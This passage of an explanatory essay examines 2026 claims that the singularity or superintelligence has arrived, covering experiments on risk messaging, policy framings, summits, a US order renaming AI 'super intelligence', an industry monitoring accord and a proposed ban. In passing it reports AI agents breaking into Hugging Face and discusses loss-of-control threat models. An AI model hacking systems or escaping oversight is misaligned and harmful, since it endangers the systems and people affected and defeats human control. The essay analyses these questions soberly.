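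Maréchal points to a more direct financial interest. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, sold shares to the public in June 2026, and she writes that much of its pitch to investors relied on the claim that the AI industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. She describes these as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings, which goes well beyond the usual definitions. OpenAI has a similar incentive because of its own share offering, ahead of which it dropped some projects, according to The Indian Express.

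O'Sullivan and Maréchal disagree about what the speakers believe. O'Sullivan treats their predictions as disguised politics. Maréchal thinks many of the speakers are sincere, and considers that more dangerous, because people who believe in a coming superintelligence may go to extraordinary lengths to build it. Musk could also profit from a claim he sincerely believes, so showing that he stands to gain doesn't show that he is lying.

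The historian of technology Lee Vinsel extended this criticism to the critics, coining the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. On this view, someone who says that OpenAI's models are about to escape human control is also telling investors that those models are powerful. For this reason, some people called the Hugging Face incident a marketing stunt.

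The sociology of expectations, a branch of the study of science and technology, offers an explanation of how such claims spread that does not assume bad faith. A promise about a technology attracts investors and recruits. Rivals then feel that they must make the same promise or lose investors and recruits themselves, and governments plan for the technology because everyone seems to expect it. The added money and people make the technology more likely to succeed, so the promise may partly fulfil itself. This is close to Fisher and Severini's worry that belief in inevitable AGI could cause a race to build it. However, the explanation applies equally to promises that came true and to promises that did not.

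Hassabis, an insider, partly agrees with the critics. He said at Stanford that some of his peers sounded far too certain, and that raising money might be an ulterior motive for some of their messages. His own line would have been unusual marketing, since his interviewer, Stanford's president Jonathan Levin, suggested that Google's press team might not have been thrilled with it.

Self-interest is not good evidence on its own, because it can explain conflicting positions. It can explain why Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe AI, since Huang and others suspect that large companies want rules that favour them. It can also explain why Altman, in the July interview, called rival companies' visions "terrifying" and described a choice between AI authoritarianism and liberty. Huang's scepticism can be explained the same way. In September he told a conference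 that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

People with little to gain have also given warnings. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose valuable shares as a result. Most of the researchers who expressed concern about extinction in the latest AI Impacts survey work outside the leading companies. They may still gain attention or research funding, but much less than Musk gained from the SpaceX share sale. However, these warnings are mostly about what may happen. The claim that the singularity has already begun comes mainly from people who run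 AI companies, so it has less independent support.

A claim can be self-interested and true, as when a drug company announces that its drug works. The speaker's interest affects only how much weight the announcement should have. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing the singularity if it has begun and a 60% chance if it has not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it had begun should raise that estimate only to 60% after hearing the announcement.

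### Whether existential risk distracts people

O'Sullivan's complaint about distraction has a long history. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes this view. Researchers can test one claim in the complaint, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms.

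*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

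Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

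Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The figure in brackets is a P value, the chance of finding a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual cut-off of 0.05, about three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance.

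| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms, 1–10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
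| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In Study 2, participants who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 found a small and uncertain change in the opposite direction. The evidence is therefore against a strong distraction effect, though the Study 2 result means a weak one can't be ruled out.

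The headlines made existential risk seem only slightly more plausible. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

The interpretation of these results depends on the exact questions. In the first study, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which combines likelihood with capability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately in the later studies. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who feared a catastrophe in 2050 could still give a low rating. Participants also rated the impact of existential risks as roughly equal to that of immediate harms and of benefits. That is strange if they took the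 questions literally, because the end of humanity would be far worse than biased software. The scale stopped at ten, which may have left them no room to express the difference.

The study also measured something narrower than what the critics fear. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could give both high ratings. Parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so existential risk could displace other subjects there even if no individual reader cared any less about them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

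### Whether the choice of words matters

Some earlier research found that labels alone can affect opinion. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues described the same kinds of decision-making systems to different people as "artificial intelligence", "algorithms" or "computer programs", among other terms. The term changed how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

Riemer and Peter blame a related effect, which they call "anthropomorphic seduction", for the belief that AI is waking up. They argue that because the systems talk like people, it is easy to assume there is a mind behind the words. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms has such an effect. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and asked for their views on AI before and after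 giving them seven or eight pages of articles to read. After excluding people who failed a reading test, they had 815 participants.

The main groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each text had two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles warning of catastrophe, which included a comparison of AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

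The human terms made little or no difference to whether people expected to lose control of AI, whether they expected it to replace workers, or whom they blamed for its mistakes. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, so they could find evidence that an effect was small or absent, rather than just fail to detect a large one. The catastrophe articles did change people's views substantially, and also led them to use more human terms when describing a chatbot in their own words.

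These results suggest the content of a warning matters more than whether it describes a machine as "thinking". They don't refute Riemer and Peter, whose concern is how AI systems talk to people rather than how journalists describe them. The catastrophe articles also differed from the others in subject, tone and argument, so the experiment can't show which of these changed people's minds. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi compared the word "singularity" with a plainer description of the same events.

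In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Based on a message test with 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. But a message that raises concern about jobs won't necessarily increase support for policies against an intelligence explosion. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public.

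### From a survey to public opinion

Americans already had a poor opinion of AI before Altman's podcast. Levin told Hassabis that surveys showed very negative views in the United States, perhaps more negative than in other countries. Hassabis replied that the public was right to be concerned, but said that he had seen enthusiasm among young people in India.

People can dislike AI without expecting a singularity. Roytburg describes a survey by Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest-rate test, and his colleagues. It covered groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, and most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. That would be a large effect for a single technology but far short of a growth explosion.

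Investors did not react as though Huang had announced a turning point either. On the first trading day after he declared AGI, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. One analyst attributed the rise to OpenAI regaining its lead over rivals, which depends on how good Astra is rather than on what Huang called it. Halperin said the release had barely affected real interest rates, and forecast something like the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard.

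The experiments can't show how much the claims of 2026 have changed opinion, because they measure what people think minutes after reading a text that researchers paid them to read. Outside a survey, many people would never open the article, and those who did might forget it within a week. Anyone who followed the news in late July 2026 could also have read that the singularity had arrived, that it had not, and that the whole idea was made up. Competing messages like these may partly cancel each other out, whereas the participants in Hou's catastrophe group read only one side.

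Real debate could also affect opinion more than an experiment does. Hou and colleagues point out that small changes might accumulate when people encounter the same language for years. A statement from a famous executive may be more persuasive than an anonymous headline, and events can make it more believable. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in 2024, when it was easier to dismiss a machine escaping its developers' control as speculation. Two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Repeating the experiment now with statements by Altman and Musk among the headlines, and surveying participants again some weeks later, would show whether such claims have a lasting effect.

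## How each framing shapes policy

The public has not made up its mind about the singularity, but politicians and company leaders have already used each framing to argue for a policy, and these policies conflict.

| How people frame advanced AI | Policy they usually recommend | What the policy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion that people may not control | Halt frontier development, or slow it down | Someone can enforce the limit, and researchers use the extra time well |
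| A growth explosion | Prepare taxes, ownership rules and institutions in advance | Governments see the change coming early enough to act |
| A normal technology | Build resilience and reduce uncertainty | Society can survive its failures and learn from them |
| A race for an enormous prize | Accelerate, and remove regulation | Arriving first matters more than arriving carefully |
| A secular religion | Discount the prophecies and deal with present harms | The warnings have no good evidence behind them |

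These pairings are loose, because people who expect the same future can disagree about what governments can do about it. Yudkowsky and Amodei both take an intelligence explosion seriously, but Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023, while Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development but continue it. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Someone who expects an explosion but thinks a ban is unenforceable may even decide to race, to be in control when it happens.

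### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means limiting how many people, companies and countries can build or obtain powerful AI. Governments could license developers, restrict chip exports, or forbid companies to publish weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI models would be hard to enforce and would make the world more fragile. Knowledge of how to build these models is widespread, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. A stolen model fits on a few disks, so inspectors would find it harder to detect than a nuclear enrichment plant. Restrictions would also leave a small number of companies in control of the technology. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same two or three models, one flaw could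 affect all of them at once.

"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means accepting that some harm will happen and limiting how far it spreads and how long it lasts. Its proposals include AI incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and better defences against hacking. It also recommends that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for instance by funding research on risks and requiring companies to disclose how people use their products. Many of these measures would help whichever framing turned out to be right, which is a strong reason to adopt them while experts disagree.

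The usual reply is that resilience fails if nobody survives the first catastrophe. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) made the general point that people cannot handle threats to the whole species by trial and error, because they get no chance to learn from the error. Suppose society faces 20 serious AI incidents and each has a 1% chance of being one from which it never recovers. The chance of getting through all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Lessons from earlier incidents may reduce the risk from later ones, but only if society recovers from the earlier ones.

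Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI system could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe without failing visibly first. If they are right, smaller failures will probably come before a fatal one. Nonproliferation has a similar weakness, since a single leak can defeat it. If one uncontained model could end civilisation, restrictions would have to hold until somebody had built a defence, so supporters of nonproliferation need resilience as well. They can still argue that delaying the spread of such models is worthwhile.

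If AI is a normal technology, a licensing system protects large companies from competition for no good reason, but a later government could repeal it. If AI is not normal and a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall it after thousands of people have downloaded it. Even someone who finds catastrophe unlikely therefore has some reason to be cautious about publishing the weights of the most capable models, but much less reason to restrict the models that most people use.

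### From Asilomar to Bletchley

When a policy follows a warning, the warning may have caused it, or both may have had the same cause. If a decision-maker cites the warning as a reason for the policy, that is better evidence of the warning's influence than the order of events.

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, held a panel on long-term futures at Asilomar in California, where biologists had drawn up guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and it suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

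The panel's clearest result was a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, which Horvitz funded in 2014 to build on the panel's work. The American government took a similar line to the panel's in 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council wrote in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The panel may not have influenced that sentence, since most AI researchers would probably have told the government the same thing.

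In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he said this to correct an early version of the letter and didn't present it as agreement. The letter had a clearer effect in Brussels. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law cited it in April when they called for a world summit on AI, although they found some of its statements alarmist.

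The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said publicly in response that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, he quoted the statement in full to explain why he took the risk seriously.

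This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a framing affected a government's decision. It doesn't show that the statement was necessary, because Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before it appeared, and his government had announced a £100 million taskforce on large models in April. The statement probably influenced the summit's topic more than Britain's decision to act on AI.

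Politicians accepted the extinction framing's account of the problem without adopting its most drastic remedy. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but they didn't agree to limit development. Sunak said in the October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

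### From safety to security

Later summits dropped "safety" from their names. The 2025 meeting in Paris was the AI Action Summit and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Three days after Vance's speech, on 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The timing suggests that Britain wanted to please the new American administration, as does the fact that both countries had just declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and governments rarely prepare a reorganisation in three days.

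The one real addition under the new name was a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. Much of the institute's other work continued. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a subject as central to the intelligence-explosion framing as any. The United States had gone further in June 2025, renaming its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

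### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, this time targeting superintelligence instead of all large models. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice. Support for a ban therefore crossed party lines, but the signatories might still disagree about which laboratory projects to stop, since nobody had built a superintelligence.

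Amodei asked for less. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies;
- coordination between companies on the pace of progress;
- cooperation between governments around the world.

Anthropic committed to admitting the outside evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman's promise resulted directly from the essay, although admitting evaluators doesn't slow anything down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)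 reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model.

Coordinating on pace is the hardest of the three steps for companies to take alone. Competitors who agree to produce less, or later, risk breaking antitrust law, so they may need a government's permission. President Trump offered no encouragement. Within two days of the essay, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). At the end of the month, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

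### The order that renamed AI

Trump did adopt a word from the debate. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he proposed calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) pointed out the next day that this was already a technical term. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and that the order telling agencies to use the term cites no other consultation.

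He signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September, a week after the speech. The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

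The first section of the order claims that today's most advanced systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The definition in the third section doesn't depend on that claim, because it gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that law as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments in pursuit of objectives set by people.

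An email filter that has learned to recognise spam fits this description, and so does a program that recommends films. Neither is close to superintelligence as Bostrom and other writers on AI use the word. Trump changed the word without changing what it refers to. The order is therefore not evidence that the government believes superhuman AI has arrived, and it contains no measures for dealing with such AI.

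The order's stated purpose is accuracy. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes a White House fact sheet that says the old name implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence". Hindustan Times instead describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image, when many Americans blame it for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. Experiments have found that labels can change how much people trust a system, so the new name might have some effect. It could also backfire, because the word "super" may not reassure people who worry about losing control of AI.

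The legal effect is small so far. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises companies that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. The practical difficulty is that, under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The firm suggests that companies choose their wording carefully when bidding for federal work, but keep the older term when citing a law that contains it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has already posted a notice that it is changing its language.

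Trump has gone well beyond the text. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, annoyed by a Fox News presenter who kept using the old term, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new one mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge such a rule in court as compelled speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

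The part of the order that could matter most was also due on 28 November. Trump had given his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities in the first section, and to advise whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The White House had not announced a draft by early December, and the press does not appear to have reported one. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter notes.

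Only Congress can put a new definition into law. If it adopted one based on the most advanced systems, laws that rely on the current wording might no longer cover simpler software, such as a program that scores applications for benefits. A much broader definition would bring more software under those laws. In either case, a change that began as branding would alter who has to obey existing rules.

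### The White House accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has four layers:

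1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the whole arrangement.

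Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it directly, though it might still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them could face a claim for deceptive practices, or for misleading investors if its shares trade publicly. The audits could vary a great deal because the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard).

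Amodei's essay may have influenced the accord, which came 17 days later and provides for external evaluators that resemble his first step. Independent audits were also among the points on which Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed with the *AI 2027* group, and the line about hacking reads like a response to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The companies may have been able to accept outside evaluation because several framings and at least one embarrassing incident supported it. They did not accept a limit on speed, which only the intelligence-explosion framing clearly supports, and they promised to meet regularly about safety standards but not about pace.

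The political message was to keep developing AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members.

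In a follow-up to the accord, the companies met officials again in early December and promised to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. They also want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. If they keep to these dates, the accord will have led to practical changes as well as a change in vocabulary.

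### Two names for one dialogue

The new term had entered diplomacy before Trump signed the order. On 25 September, after he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). According to the United States, both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the new term.

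The two governments appear to be referring to the same talks, so the difference in names matters little for now, but it could matter if they ever negotiate limits. A treaty on "super intelligence" as the American order uses the term would cover nearly all AI software, while a treaty using Bostrom's definition would cover no existing system. Negotiators would have to define the term, as arms-control treaties define the missiles they cover.

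### Wang's essay and the Riemann proof

In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on social media that began "Superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, had to explain that he was using the word in its older sense and not as Trump's name for AI. Wang warned that people might lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and wrote that they should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He also wanted the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable.

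Wang thought a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path", but he did not describe an alternative. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's own work or asked the government to intervene. Fithian proposed that training of new frontier models stop immediately and that a similar halt be negotiated with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and saw the danger in the people who control the technology.

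Common Dreams interpreted the essay as an implicit response to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had posted a four-page note on 20 November announcing a proof he had found with Claude. He released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that Claude had "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

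International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof on 21 November, so Common Dreams' description of the claim as unverified is out of date. Lean can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools therefore matched Alpöge's theorem to the library's version of the hypothesis, while other programs checked the proof itself, which runs to about 17 million lines. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general version.

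Mathematicians do not yet understand the argument. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its president says the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era".

The proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute to research at the highest level in a field where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence for Wang's forecast, which covers nearly every field. It also provides little evidence about control, since Alpöge chose the problem and directed the project.

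### A ban in Congress

Members of Congress used Wang's essay, which gave them an ally inside the industry, to repeat demands they had already made. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked for the same two measures and a moratorium on data centres. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had proposed the ban two months earlier (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and Ansari was one of the bill's original supporters.

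The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its main provisions:

- Developers could not train or modify advanced AI systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.
- An advanced system is generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the department would adjust every year.
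- Artificial superintelligence is AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
- People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

The definition of superintelligence differs from both Bostrom's and Trump's. A system that could design lethal viruses might meet it without surpassing people at much else. That makes sense for a law about danger, but a court would struggle to decide whether a system that has harmed nobody is "capable" of disempowering humanity. The computing threshold is much easier to apply, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that amount. The pause would therefore stop nearly all frontier work, whether or not it led towards superintelligence.

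Democrats won both houses in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them. Trump, whose administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models, could veto a ban. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

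A disclosure bill seems more likely to pass than a ban, though Trump could veto that too. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, but the Republican colleague who sponsored it with her has not yet accepted the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. A separate bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

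The disclosure rules would treat an intelligence explosion as something to measure. A well-written rule could require companies to report how much they spend on running AI systems to do research, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues could not find. That information would help both people who fear an explosion and people who doubt one, so legislators could ask for it without first choosing between the framings.
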